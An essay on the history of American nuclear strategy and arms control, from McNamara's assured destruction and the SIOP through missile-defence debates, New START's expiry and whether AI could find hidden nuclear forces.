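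Other officials had made similar estimates. Brookings lists Admiral Arleigh Burke, who thought 232 warheads would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union, and General Maxwell Taylor, who wrote in 1960 of "a few hundred" missiles. McNamara's figure was 400 megatons. But he had advised President Kennedy against "minimum deterrence" based on submarines alone, according to the National Security Archive (2020). He wanted a force large enough to deliver those 400 megatons after the worst attack he could plausibly imagine.

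The criteria were not based on evidence about what would deter anyone, and the case of China shows that they could be changed to fit what the weapons could do. In 1964 the Joint Staff, which works for the Joint Chiefs, found that killing 30 per cent of the Chinese population, or 212 million people, would take an "exorbitant" number of weapons because 84 per cent of the population was rural. It suggested planning to destroy 30 cities and kill 30 per cent of the *urban* population instead, and judged that China would then no longer be a viable nation.

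McNamara's case against damage limitation was better supported. He estimated that a Soviet attack in the 1970s would kill 163 million of 210 million Americans if the United States spent nothing extra. Fallout shelters costing about $5 billion would reduce that to 120 million. Even if the Soviet Union attacked military targets first and cities later, a $30 billion programme of shelters, defences and counterforce weapons would still leave 41 million dead. American missiles could substantially reduce the attack on cities only if the delay was at least an hour, and bombers needed eight hours. He also expected that the Soviet Union could cancel any improvement for less than it cost the United States.

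This is a strong argument against the hope of coming through a nuclear war nearly unharmed. It is a weaker argument against damage limitation in general, because by McNamara's own figures shelters alone would have saved 43 million people. Herman Kahn had thought differences of that size were well worth planning for.

The Soviet build-up that followed didn't settle the argument, because both sides could cite it as evidence. The CIA had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by 1970, but the actual number was 1,440. Supporters of counterforce concluded that American restraint had not produced Soviet restraint. But the build-up also fitted McNamara's warning that Moscow could afford to overwhelm an American attempt at damage limitation.

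### The plan that did not change

McNamara changed his policy but not the war plan. The Joint Staff reviewed the guidance for that plan, the SIOP, in June 1964, six months after his switch, and the National Security Archive has published the review. The top priority was still to destroy the enemy's military capabilities, starting with nuclear weapons, and attacking cities was a "secondary concern". Planners wanted a 95 per cent chance of severe damage to the most important nuclear targets. Two of the five attack options were pre-emptive, for use if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was about to begin.

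The plans grew with the arsenal. Burr (2005) reports in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, a collection of documents from the Nixon years, that by 1971 a pre-emptive strike on nuclear forces alone required about 3,200 bombs and warheads to destroy 1,700 installations. The largest option used about 4,200.

Officials knew that such a strike would not protect the country. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson told President Kennedy that unacceptable damage would be unavoidable in a nuclear war. A government study completed around the start of 1972 concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. So for at least eight years the plan prioritized a task that government analysts thought would largely fail.

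McNamara's table helps explain why. If 400 warheads do most of the possible damage to cities, a country with thousands has to aim the rest at something else. He argued in the 1964 memo that using the whole force against cities would be a poor way to limit damage to the United States. He also wanted some counterforce capability in case the Soviet Union held back part of its force. The falling returns that justified limiting the arsenal therefore also justified aiming much of it at military targets. Once those were on the target list, each new Soviet installation that American intelligence found created demand for more warheads.

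Assured destruction was a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy, and the SIOP was a plan for using them. People who debated American strategy in public often confused the two, partly because McNamara spoke as if the rule described the strategy. In 1967 he called assured destruction "the very essence of the whole deterrence concept".

### Limited options

Richard Nixon received his first SIOP briefing in January 1969, a week after taking office. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were startled by how massive the planned attacks were, and doubted that a president could credibly threaten them in a crisis. In 1970 Nixon asked publicly whether a president should be left with no choice but to order the mass killing of enemy civilians, knowing that the mass killing of Americans would follow. Kennedy had made much the same complaint in 1962.

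Kissinger wanted smaller attacks that could show resolve without destroying the Soviet Union. Analysts at RAND and in the Air Force were already studying them. General Richard Yudkin, one of the Air Force's main advocates of the idea, accepted that using a few weapons would increase the pressure for an all-out attack, but thought the pressure against one would remain stronger on both sides. A senior CIA official doubted that the Soviet Union would ever start with a limited attack. A Pentagon study found that American command centres were unlikely to survive well enough to run a limited nuclear war.

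Burr writes that Kissinger dismissed doubts about controlling escalation. In early 1974 Nixon signed a directive ordering plans for a wide range of limited attacks. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, had already described the policy to the press and given more emphasis to counterforce, so it became known as the Schlesinger Doctrine. He argued that a threat to destroy all of an opponent's cities had credibility "close to zero" if the opponent could do the same in return. William Kaufmann had said nearly the same about massive retaliation twenty years earlier.

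The new element was a presidential order to prepare such plans in advance. It led to an unusually specific public argument about how many people a limited war would kill. According to Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American missile silos would kill about 800,000 civilians. The estimate assumed one warhead per silo and extensive civil defence that people actually used.

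The assumptions made limited war look less deadly than it probably would have been. To destroy a silo, a warhead has to explode within a few hundred metres of it, so the fireball touches the ground and produces a lot of fallout. Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* adds that standard military planning assigned two warheads to each silo in case one failed. An attack with one warhead per silo would therefore have killed fewer people than a realistic attack and left more American missiles intact.

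### The countervailing strategy and its critics

In July 1980 President Carter approved Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which set out a "countervailing strategy". His defense secretary, Harold Brown, said assured destruction was still "the bedrock of nuclear deterrence", but he also wanted options for attacking Soviet military forces and the Soviet leadership's means of control, while keeping a large reserve. The aim was to convince Soviet leaders that they could not expect to win a nuclear war at any level.

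Brown said the strategy in PD-59 was less of a departure than people often claimed, and the declassified plans support him. The SIOP had targeted nuclear forces throughout, and its top-priority task in the Nixon years already included political and military control centres. PD-59 mostly brought public policy closer to what the planners had been doing.

Colin Gray and Keith Payne thought it did not go far enough. In "Victory Is Possible", published in *Foreign Policy* that summer, they argued that the United States needed a plausible way to win a nuclear war if it wanted to threaten one on behalf of its allies. They said it should aim to destroy the Soviet state's political control, because Soviet leaders valued that above all. They thought counterforce strikes, civil defence and missile defences together might hold American deaths to about 20 million.

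In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), Jervis argued that both the countervailing strategy and its more ambitious rivals treated nuclear weapons as if they were conventional ones. In a conventional war, a country has to defeat the enemy's army before it can do much harm to the population. A nuclear state can destroy its opponent's cities even while losing the war by every other measure, so having more surviving missiles gives the opponent's leaders little protection.

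The figure of 20 million is hard to believe. McNamara had expected about twice as many, even with $30 billion of spending and favourable conditions, and by 1980 the Soviet arsenal was much larger than the one he had planned against. Destroying the Soviet leadership also conflicted with keeping a war limited, since someone in Moscow had to be able to agree to stop. For this reason, the SIOP allowed a president to spare command centres in Moscow.

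Gray and Payne had a better point about credibility. Jervis could explain why Soviet leaders would be cautious, but his answer on protecting allies depended on those leaders believing that the United States cared more about Western Europe than they did.

### What accuracy changes

A better missile can change the facts in this dispute very quickly. Suppose an attacker knows exactly where a silo is. Let the lethal radius be the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, and the median miss distance be the distance within which half the warheads land. For one warhead that works properly:

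kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ median miss distance)²)

If the two distances are equal, the kill probability is 50 per cent. Halving the miss distance makes the ratio 2 and its square 4, so the silo's chance of surviving falls to 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, and the kill probability rises to about 94 per cent.

Explosive power matters much less than accuracy. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so an attacker would need a warhead eight times as powerful to get the same improvement as halving the miss distance.

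In 1965, while McNamara was publicly committing himself to assured destruction, the United States got a missile that made counterforce look much more practical. The first Minuteman missiles had a median miss distance of 1.1 nautical miles. The Minuteman II, available from late that year, reduced it to about 0.3. If a warhead could destroy its target from up to 0.3 nautical miles away, its chance of doing so would have risen from 5 per cent to 50 per cent.

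Accuracy has less effect on the final outcome than on the kill probability. If an attacker fires one warhead at each of 200 silos, 100 silos survive at a kill probability of 50 per cent, and about 12 survive at 94 per cent. At the higher probability, a second warhead for each silo would leave about one. But if one warhead in five fails before reaching its target, two warheads per silo still leave about 12. Destroying the other 188 may be a great success for the attacker's air force, but the 12 surviving missiles could still destroy 12 cities, or more if they carry several warheads each.

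The formula also covers only targets whose positions the attacker knows. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's former national security adviser, found that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its missile force. But the Soviet Union could not destroy American bombers and submarines at the same time, so it did not have a winning first strike.

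### Counterforce after the Cold War

In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that the chance of a single American land-based warhead destroying a very hard silo had risen from 54 per cent in 1985 to 74 per cent. For a submarine-launched warhead, it had risen from 9 per cent to 80 per cent. They argued that hiding was getting harder as well, because better sensors and data processing had made mobile missiles easier to track.

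*The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) concluded that mutual vulnerability is reversible. Brendan Green reached a similar view in *The Revolution That Failed*, a history of the US-Soviet nuclear competition in the 1970s based on declassified documents. He argued that American leaders had good strategic reasons to keep competing. A lead in some part of the military balance could reassure allies, make the opponent spend money on countermeasures, and perhaps force it to change its foreign policy.

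Avey points out that none of these writers claims a disarming strike would be easy or attractive. They accept that major war between nuclear powers is unlikely, but they dispute the further claim, associated with Jervis, that secure retaliatory forces should make arms races and struggles over allies unnecessary.

The Cold War record is good evidence against that claim as a prediction but weaker evidence against it as advice, because governments might have competed for bad reasons. In *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, d'Ambruoso (2021) defends Jervis partly by giving more weight to beliefs. When neither side can safely test the military balance in battle, officials end up imagining how wars would go, and symbols of strength can matter to them even if the weapons would make little difference.

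Lieber and Press also argue that a small arsenal may deter an attack in peacetime but make one more likely during a war. The Soviet arsenal of the 1950s made American aggression less likely, but if fighting had begun, the United States would have had the motive and the means to destroy that arsenal. They think the same was true of China while its arsenal was small.

In 2016, Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter concluded that the United States should give up on damage limitation against China. They expected Chinese improvements to erode whatever capability the United States had. They thought keeping it would add little to the protection of allies, while making China more suspicious and putting both sides under more pressure to escalate in a crisis. Their reasoning resembles McNamara's, but their case was harder to make because China had few missiles that could reach the United States, whereas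 the Soviet Union could already kill most Americans when McNamara was writing.

### Two opponents at once

China's arsenal has since grown enough to change the problem. In 2022 the Pentagon expected China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. The United States would then face two large nuclear opponents, a situation specialists call the two-peer problem.

How serious a Chinese buildup is for the United States depends largely on American targeting policy. Suppose Russia has 300 silos and China has 20. A counterforce policy that assigns two warheads to each silo requires 640 warheads. If China builds another 300 silos, the requirement rises to 1,240, even if some of the new silos are empty, because the United States can't be sure which ones. Assured destruction requires far fewer additional warheads, because China has no more large cities than before.

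Assured destruction doesn't completely remove the problem. Russia and China together could destroy more American silos and bombers than either could alone. After a war with one of them, Washington would want enough weapons left to deter the other. More submarines at sea would help with both dangers and wouldn't require an extra American warhead for every new Chinese one.

American guidance has continued to favour counterforce. President Obama's 2013 guidance required significant counterforce capabilities and rejected minimum deterrence. President Biden's 2024 guidance required planning to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. The review that Elbridge Colby previewed in August 2026 would be a bigger change than either if it does play down damage limitation. But presidents and secretaries of defense have announced new doctrines before, and the war plan has changed much less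 than their public statements have.

Most of the arguments in these rounds had an earlier version, though the circumstances were different each time:

| Later argument | Earlier version | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger's limited options, 1974 | McNamara's speeches of 1962; Schelling's paper on Berlin, 1961 | A president ordered detailed plans in advance |
| PD-59, 1980 | The SIOP of the 1960s | Public policy moved closer to the war plan |
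| Gray and Payne on victory, 1980 | Kahn on surviving a nuclear war, 1960 | The main target became the Soviet state's political control |
| Lieber and Press on vulnerable forces, 2017 and 2020 | Wohlstetter on the second strike, 1959 | Submarine missiles could destroy silos, and sensors could track some mobile missiles |
| The two-peer problem, 2020s | SIOP options for attacking the Soviet Union and China together | China could retaliate with hundreds of warheads |

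The right-hand column contains new weapons, evidence and policies but hardly any new concepts. That is consistent with a stagnant field, but the argument also returned because circumstances changed, not only because strategists failed to learn. For example, an analyst who correctly judged damage limitation against China to be feasible in 2000 would have had to reconsider by 2026.

### Could AI find the hidden forces?

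Submarines and mobile missiles are the main reason accurate warheads have not ended mutual vulnerability. If AI could locate them, they would become targets, as silos already are.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think this is possible but unlikely, and explain why in an 80,000 Hours interview (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. Mobile missiles are the easier target. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at tasks like recognising a launcher in a large set of images.

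The attacker's speed matters because a launcher keeps moving after a satellite sees it. If it drives at 60 kilometres an hour and the attack arrives 30 minutes later, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI helps reduce the delay to five minutes, the circle shrinks to about 80 square kilometres. But the defender has cheap countermeasures. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area of the circle. Decoy vehicles and netting over roads also force the attacker to search more places and trust each sighting less.

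Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine makes very little noise compared with the ocean around it. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and underwater drones, but the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to confuse them. The attacker also has to find every submarine at once, since one may carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all.

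The chances of destroying each submarine might not be independent. A breakthrough in detection could work against all ten or against none, and the attacker's chance of destroying them all would then be closer to 95 per cent. But the attacker could not run a realistic test of the whole attack, so its leaders would have to risk the country on a system that nobody had used.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattacks perhaps the most plausible danger. An attack on the networks that carry launch orders might delay retaliation while the attacker searched for the remaining weapons. Such an attack would be just as hard to test, because a failed trial could start a war. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic retaliation system.

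AI may also help the side that is hiding its forces. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, suggests that AI could insert false images into satellite feeds or direct underwater drones that imitate submarines. Leaders who could not trust their information about the enemy's forces might be less tempted to strike first, but they might also build more weapons to be safe.

These arguments make a deliberate attack in peacetime look very unlikely, even with much better AI. They are less reassuring about a crisis, because AI could lower Ellsberg's critical risk, the estimated chance of being attacked above which striking first looks better than waiting, even if a first strike would still be unsafe.

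Winter-Levy warns that a state could become vulnerable for a time if AI improved faster than the state could adapt its forces. The state might not know, because a rival's progress in analysing intelligence can be nearly invisible. A government unsure whether it was vulnerable might give more officers the authority to launch, or prepare to fire on warning of an attack, even if its submarines were still as well hidden as before.

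## Why did the debates over arms control and missile defence repeat themselves?

The other way to limit the damage of a nuclear war is to shoot down missiles after launch. Americans have had four main debates about missile defence: over the Safeguard system in 1969–72, after President Reagan's "Star Wars" speech of 1983, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, and over Golden Dome since 2025. The technology was different each time, but both supporters and opponents relied on ideas published by 1961.

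### Cooperation between enemies

In the 1950s most people saw disarmament as the opposite of military policy. In an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) proposed widening the subject to include military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely, or smaller and less violent if it came. His 1961 book with Morton Halperin added a third aim, reducing the cost of being prepared.

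Schelling and Halperin claimed that the superpowers had common interests even in military policy, where their conflict seemed sharpest. This was a bold proposal in a country that still remembered McCarthyism. As Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, hardened cold warriors did accept that the two sides might have some interests in common. Schelling and Halperin's logic implied that Americans would be safer if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy, though Jervis finds that the early writers rarely said so.

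The three aims can conflict. Missile defence, for example, might save millions of lives in a war but also make the war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. If its enemy fires all its missiles, 900 warheads get through, so the defence is nearly useless. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, it can stop all 100 that are left. The enemy may therefore see the defence as preparation for a first strike, and build more missiles or fire early in a crisis.

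Defending missile silos should strengthen deterrence, because more missiles would survive to retaliate. Deterrence theory therefore implies that a country should defend its weapons but not its people, which many people find perverse.

### Safeguard

In 1967 President Johnson's administration announced Sentinel, a thin defence of the whole country against the few missiles China was expected to build. Residents of Boston, Chicago and other cities protested when the Army looked for missile sites nearby. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but would first protect the silos of the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile.

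The new purpose suited arms control theory much better, but Safeguard's supporters did not agree on it. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) reports that Henry Kissinger told Nixon that one group wanted only to protect the missiles, for fear of an arms race, while the other saw Safeguard as a first step towards defending cities against the Soviet Union. A Soviet planner watching the construction could not have known which group would win.

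Wildavsky (1969) observed in *The Politics of ABM* that people who had believed in nuclear deterrence were now challenging it by supporting missile defence, while critics on the left, who had been sceptical of it, had become its firmest defenders.

### Five per cent or twenty-five?

The best-known technical dispute was about whether Minuteman needed protection. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist at MIT, calculated that a quarter of the missiles would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. Albert Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, put the figure at 5 per cent. They compared notes on 22 April 1969, and Wohlstetter later listed where they differed.

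| Assumption | Rathjens | Wohlstetter |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-9 missiles | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy and reliability | The same | The same |
| Warheads on each missile | Four of 1 megaton | Three of 5 megatons |
| Strength of American silos | About two-thirds above the official estimate | The official estimate |
| Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | About 60% | About 99% |
| Soviet missiles that fail | Nobody replaces them | Other missiles replace many of them |
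| Minuteman missiles surviving | 25% | 5% |

Wohlstetter said Rathjens had misread a chart when he estimated the strength of the silos. With the official strength and the larger warheads, the estimated share of silos surviving an attack fell from 25 to 16 per cent. The reliability figure used in the calculation was secret, but assuming 75 per cent gives about the same answer. At that reliability, each warhead would have a 74 per cent chance of reaching and destroying its silo. With 1,500 warheads for 1,000 silos, the Soviet Union could aim two at half of the silos and one at the rest. About 130 of the 500 silos targeted by one warhead would survive, as would about 30 of the 500 targeted by two, for a total of about 16 per cent of all silos.

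The fall from 16 to 5 per cent came from "reprogramming", which means noticing that a missile has failed and sending another to the same target. With 75 per cent reliability, about 1,125 warheads would work, more than one for each silo. An attacker that knew about every failure could destroy nearly all the silos. Wohlstetter assumed that Soviet planners would know about only some of the failures.

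Rathjens answered that he knew of no reason to think either country could do this. Paul Doty, a biochemist and veteran adviser on arms control, was also sceptical. In *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty 1972), he pointed out that the attacker would have to choose spare missiles and change their targets within seconds, and could trust the method only after testing it on large salvos. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised three presidents, thought reprogramming feasible in principle, but said that if he were planning a first strike, he would rather have two warheads for every silo.

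Doty was not surprised by the gap between 5 and 25 per cent, because the calculation took only high-school mathematics and both men would have reached the same answer from the same assumptions. Davis and Schilling later explained the methods in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations* (1973) and tried to reconstruct both calculations for readers without access to classified information.

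In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Its committee's 1971 report largely sided with him, over the objections of five members of the society's council. Rathjens and two other scientists called the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" they knew of, according to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971). Doty found that among people he knew with detailed knowledge of the subject, every opponent of missile defence criticised the report and all but one supporter of missile defence approved of it.

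The committee seems to have been right about some of Rathjens's errors, but it left out the more important question of whether Safeguard could protect the missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) complained about this omission, since opponents had concentrated on that question. The federation was campaigning against Safeguard, but its argument was strong. Each site depended on one large, fragile radar, and the interceptors were useless if the Soviet Union destroyed it. Doty added that an attack by 500 SS-9s was close to the best case for Safeguard, because enough Minutemen would survive a much smaller attack anyway and a much larger one would overwhelm the defence.

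Nixon's own officials privately agreed with much of this. Spinardi found an estimate in a Pentagon review from the end of 1969 that a four-site Safeguard would save 200 to 300 Minutemen from an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 warheads, but that 2,000 would overwhelm it. According to one Army analysis, the first two sites would save only 20 missiles from an all-out attack. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned in 1970 that the equipment would meet its specifications but contribute very little.

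Safeguard survived a Senate vote in August 1969 when Vice-President Agnew broke a tie in its favour. The one completed site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to close it, after the country had spent more than $30 billion in 2010 prices.

### What the 1972 agreements changed

By then the superpowers had agreed not to build large defences. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. A companion agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

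Nixon's officials had defended Safeguard as a bargaining chip for these talks. Safeguard may have helped, but Doty thought Soviet opinion had begun to turn against missile defence around 1967, partly because of private discussions with American scientists.

SALT I also undermined the number that Wohlstetter and Rathjens had agreed on. It limited the Soviet Union to a little over 300 heavy missiles of the SS-9 class, not 500. With three warheads each and no reprogramming, 300 missiles would have left about a third of the Minutemen intact. But SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union replaced the SS-9 with the SS-18, which could carry ten, so 300 launchers could deliver 3,000 warheads, or three for every American silo.

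Francis Gavin observes that American leaders competed in this way, buying counterforce weapons while signing arms control treaties. In his part of *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, by Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov, he writes that soon after these agreements they began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on speed, accuracy and stealth. On this view, the agreements shifted the arms race from the quantity of weapons to their quality, which was arguably more dangerous.

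Defenders of arms control can reply that the race to build better weapons was already under way. The United States put its first multiple-warhead missiles into service in 1970, having developed them partly to get past Soviet defences. Without the ABM Treaty, both countries would probably have built larger defences and more warheads to defeat them. Gavin acknowledges in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that many people also credit the agreements with making the competition more predictable.

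Gavin's own explanation of the spending weakens the charge that the treaties caused it. He thinks the United States wanted some form of nuclear superiority to protect allies and discourage them from building their own bombs. It would have wanted those things even without a treaty. But the record shows that limits on launchers could not stop a country determined to improve its position.

Wohlstetter questioned whether an arms race in quality was bad. Hardened silos and missile submarines were improvements in quality that had made a first strike less attractive. He also thought better accuracy would let countries use smaller weapons and kill fewer civilians. This is a fair objection to blanket limits on new technology, but better accuracy also makes silos easier to destroy.

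### Star Wars and Nitze's test

In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers, particle beams and orbiting interceptors. The main technical attraction was the chance to hit a missile in its first few minutes of flight, before it released its warheads and decoys. Reagan thought it more moral to save lives than to avenge them, and offered to share the technology with Moscow. Critics answered that an imperfect defence would work best against the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike.

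Paul Nitze campaigned for Safeguard in 1969 and then helped negotiate the ABM Treaty. In February 1985, as Reagan's arms control adviser, he proposed that the United States deploy a defence only if it could survive an attack and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that the extra defence needed to stop one more warhead must cost less than the warhead.

Suppose an extra Soviet warhead costs $20 million, and an interceptor costs $15 million and has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Two interceptors stop the warhead 91 per cent of the time, but they cost $30 million, more than the warhead, so the defence fails the test. If interceptors fall to $8 million each, two cost $16 million and the defence passes. If the Soviet Union then adds a $1 million decoy that the defender can't tell from a warhead, the defender has to fire two interceptors at each. It spends $32 million to counter a warhead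 and decoy that cost $21 million, so the defence fails again.

The test turned a dispute about stability into a question that engineers could partly answer. Robert McNamara had used similar reasoning against damage limitation in the 1960s. But the test measures only whether an opponent could cancel the defence cheaply, not whether it would. A rich country might also build a defence that costs more than the countermeasures, and a poor or friendly country might not respond to it.

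SDI spent about $30 billion in its first decade without deploying a defence. At the Reykjavik summit of 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating their ballistic missiles or even all nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory. They still signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles the next year. Jervis attributes the arms control successes of those years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union rather than to new technology or clever ideas.

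### Leaving the treaty

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The technical claim was much more modest than Reagan's, since interceptors in Alaska and California were only supposed to collide with a few simple warheads from a country such as North Korea. The system grew to 44 interceptors, enough to engage 11 warheads if commanders fired four at each.

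Bush argued that Russia was no longer an enemy and that the treaty was a relic of the Cold War. Opponents predicted a new arms race. At first Bush seemed to be right. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but signed another treaty in May 2002 to cut deployed warheads by roughly two-thirds over ten years. In 2018, though, Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a manoeuvring glide vehicle, and presented them as answers to American missile defence. They may have been, but relations were so bad by then that Russia might have built them anyway.

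### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The order dropped the limit his predecessors had kept since 2002. In May he said the system, now called Golden Dome, would cost about $175 billion and be ready by the end of his term in January 2029.

The plan revives Reagan's idea of orbiting interceptors. Launching a satellite costs far less than it did in the 1980s, but an interceptor in low orbit still spends most of its time out of range of any given launch site. If one in 500 is close enough to reach a missile as it takes off, stopping ten missiles launched together from the same area takes 5,000 interceptors. An eleventh missile requires another 500, which cost $1 billion at $2 million each, so the defence fails Nitze's test unless the missile costs more than that.

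The result is better against North Korea, which may be unable to afford many more missiles, than against China and Russia, which can afford them. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly called the project deeply destabilising.

### After New START

The dispute over defences also affected the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but said Russia would stay within the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but warned that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement.

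The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump declined to extend it and called for a new and better one. A few days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. This arrangement is much weaker than a treaty, since neither side has a right to inspect the other. Both could quickly expand their deployed arsenals by loading stored warheads onto missiles they already have.

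Washington wants to include China in any future agreement, but Beijing has refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller. A common ceiling of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double the arsenal it had in 2024, while a freeze at current levels would preserve its numerical disadvantage. Neither government can determine which of these is fair by calculating their effects on stability.

### What more research could have settled

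The disagreements in these debates were of different kinds, and only some were technical.

| Disagreement | What it turned on | Could research have settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many Minutemen would survive? | Technical facts, but also a forecast of the Soviet arsenal | Partly; tests and better intelligence would have narrowed the range |
| Would Safeguard protect them? | Technical facts | Largely; officials had most of the answer by 1970 |
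| Would a defence pass Nitze's test? | Costs, and whether sensors can recognise decoys | Largely, for a specific design and opponent |
| Would the opponent respond with more weapons? | The opponent's intentions | Only partly, since the opponent might not have decided |
| Is saving lives in a war worth a higher risk of war? | Values | No, though research could estimate the lives and the risk |

Wohlstetter tested the common claim that the Pentagon drove the arms race by exaggerating Soviet plans. He compared 51 official forecasts from 1962 to 1972 with what the Soviet Union built. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only two of them. The comparison disproved the claim for that decade, but it did not show how Soviet leaders would respond to an American defence.

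Intentions matter, but the theory of arms control treats the two sides as interchangeable. Jervis notes that a government facing an aggressive state may reasonably want that state's missiles to be vulnerable, even if this reduces stability somewhat. So the argument over Safeguard would not have ended even if everyone had agreed on every number in the Minuteman calculation.

Even agreement among the experts did not always decide policy. In January 1967 Johnson met all the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon directors of research. Doty recounts that, when asked, none of them said that a national defence against a Soviet attack would work or that the country should build it. But Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap", and eight months later his administration announced Sentinel, a defence against a Chinese attack.

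## Did strategic thought revive after the Cold War?

Nuclear weapons changed fairly little after 1991, but strategists had very different countries and groups to worry about. The period is therefore a partial test of why ideas had slowed. If strategists had simply run short of new problems, the ones posed by Pakistan, North Korea and al-Qaeda should have led to new ideas.

Few scholars took up these problems at first. *Deterrence theory* (2010) describes how many people came to see deterrence as irrelevant after the Cold War, while research moved to globalisation, terrorism and why democracies rarely fight each other.

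### The second nuclear age

Some strategists who stayed with the subject argued that Cold War theory had been about the wrong opponents. Keith Payne and Colin Gray, who had argued in 1980 that the United States should plan to win a nuclear war, each wrote a book about a "second nuclear age", Payne in 1996 and Gray in 1999. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books credits Payne as one of the first to use the phrase but connects the idea mainly with Paul Bracken of Yale. Bracken's *Fire in the East* came out in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

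Bracken expected the new nuclear powers to be regional states, driven more by nationalism than by ideology. He thought they would have fragile command systems and trouble bargaining with the West, and might use chemical or biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Poor countries might also take money from their conventional forces to pay for nuclear weapons, which would leave them with fewer non-nuclear options in a crisis.

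Most Cold War models had two players, but today's nine nuclear states form 36 pairs. Most of those pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel, but the rivalries that do exist affect each other. If India builds missiles to deter China, Pakistan has to worry about them too. India and Pakistan also share a border, so their leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was real.

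Payne complained mainly that American theorists had imagined a generic, sensible opponent. He wanted governments to study what particular leaders valued and feared, an approach the Pentagon later called "tailored deterrence". It was good advice, but Jervis and the psychological critics had said much the same about the Cold War.

### Were the pessimists right?

Writers on the second nuclear age mostly expected it to be more dangerous than the first. In a 2019 article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the political scientist Christopher Fettweis compared their forecasts with events. Nine states had nuclear weapons in both 1990 and 2017, because North Korea had built some and South Africa had given up its own. Over the same period the world's stockpile fell from about 59,500 warheads to about 14,900. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard had warned that Japan and South Korea would have nuclear arsenals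 by the end of the decade if the world accepted a nuclear North Korea, but neither has built one. Fettweis also knew of no serious attempt by terrorists to build, buy or steal a nuclear weapon.

Fettweis thought the pessimists remembered the Cold War too fondly. The older nuclear states had also looked irrational to Americans. In the 1970s American hardliners insisted that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, and in 1957 Mao Zedong told Khrushchev that China could lose 300 million people in one and replace them. North Korea had been seizing ships and assassinating dissidents for decades before its first nuclear test, and Fettweis saw no increase in its aggression afterwards.

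Fettweis used research on memory to explain the nostalgia. People tend to forget unpleasant experiences, feel present fears more strongly than past ones, and remember distant events as simpler than they were. They also know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which nobody knew in 1962. His explanation may account for the pessimists' nostalgia, but it is not evidence that they were wrong.

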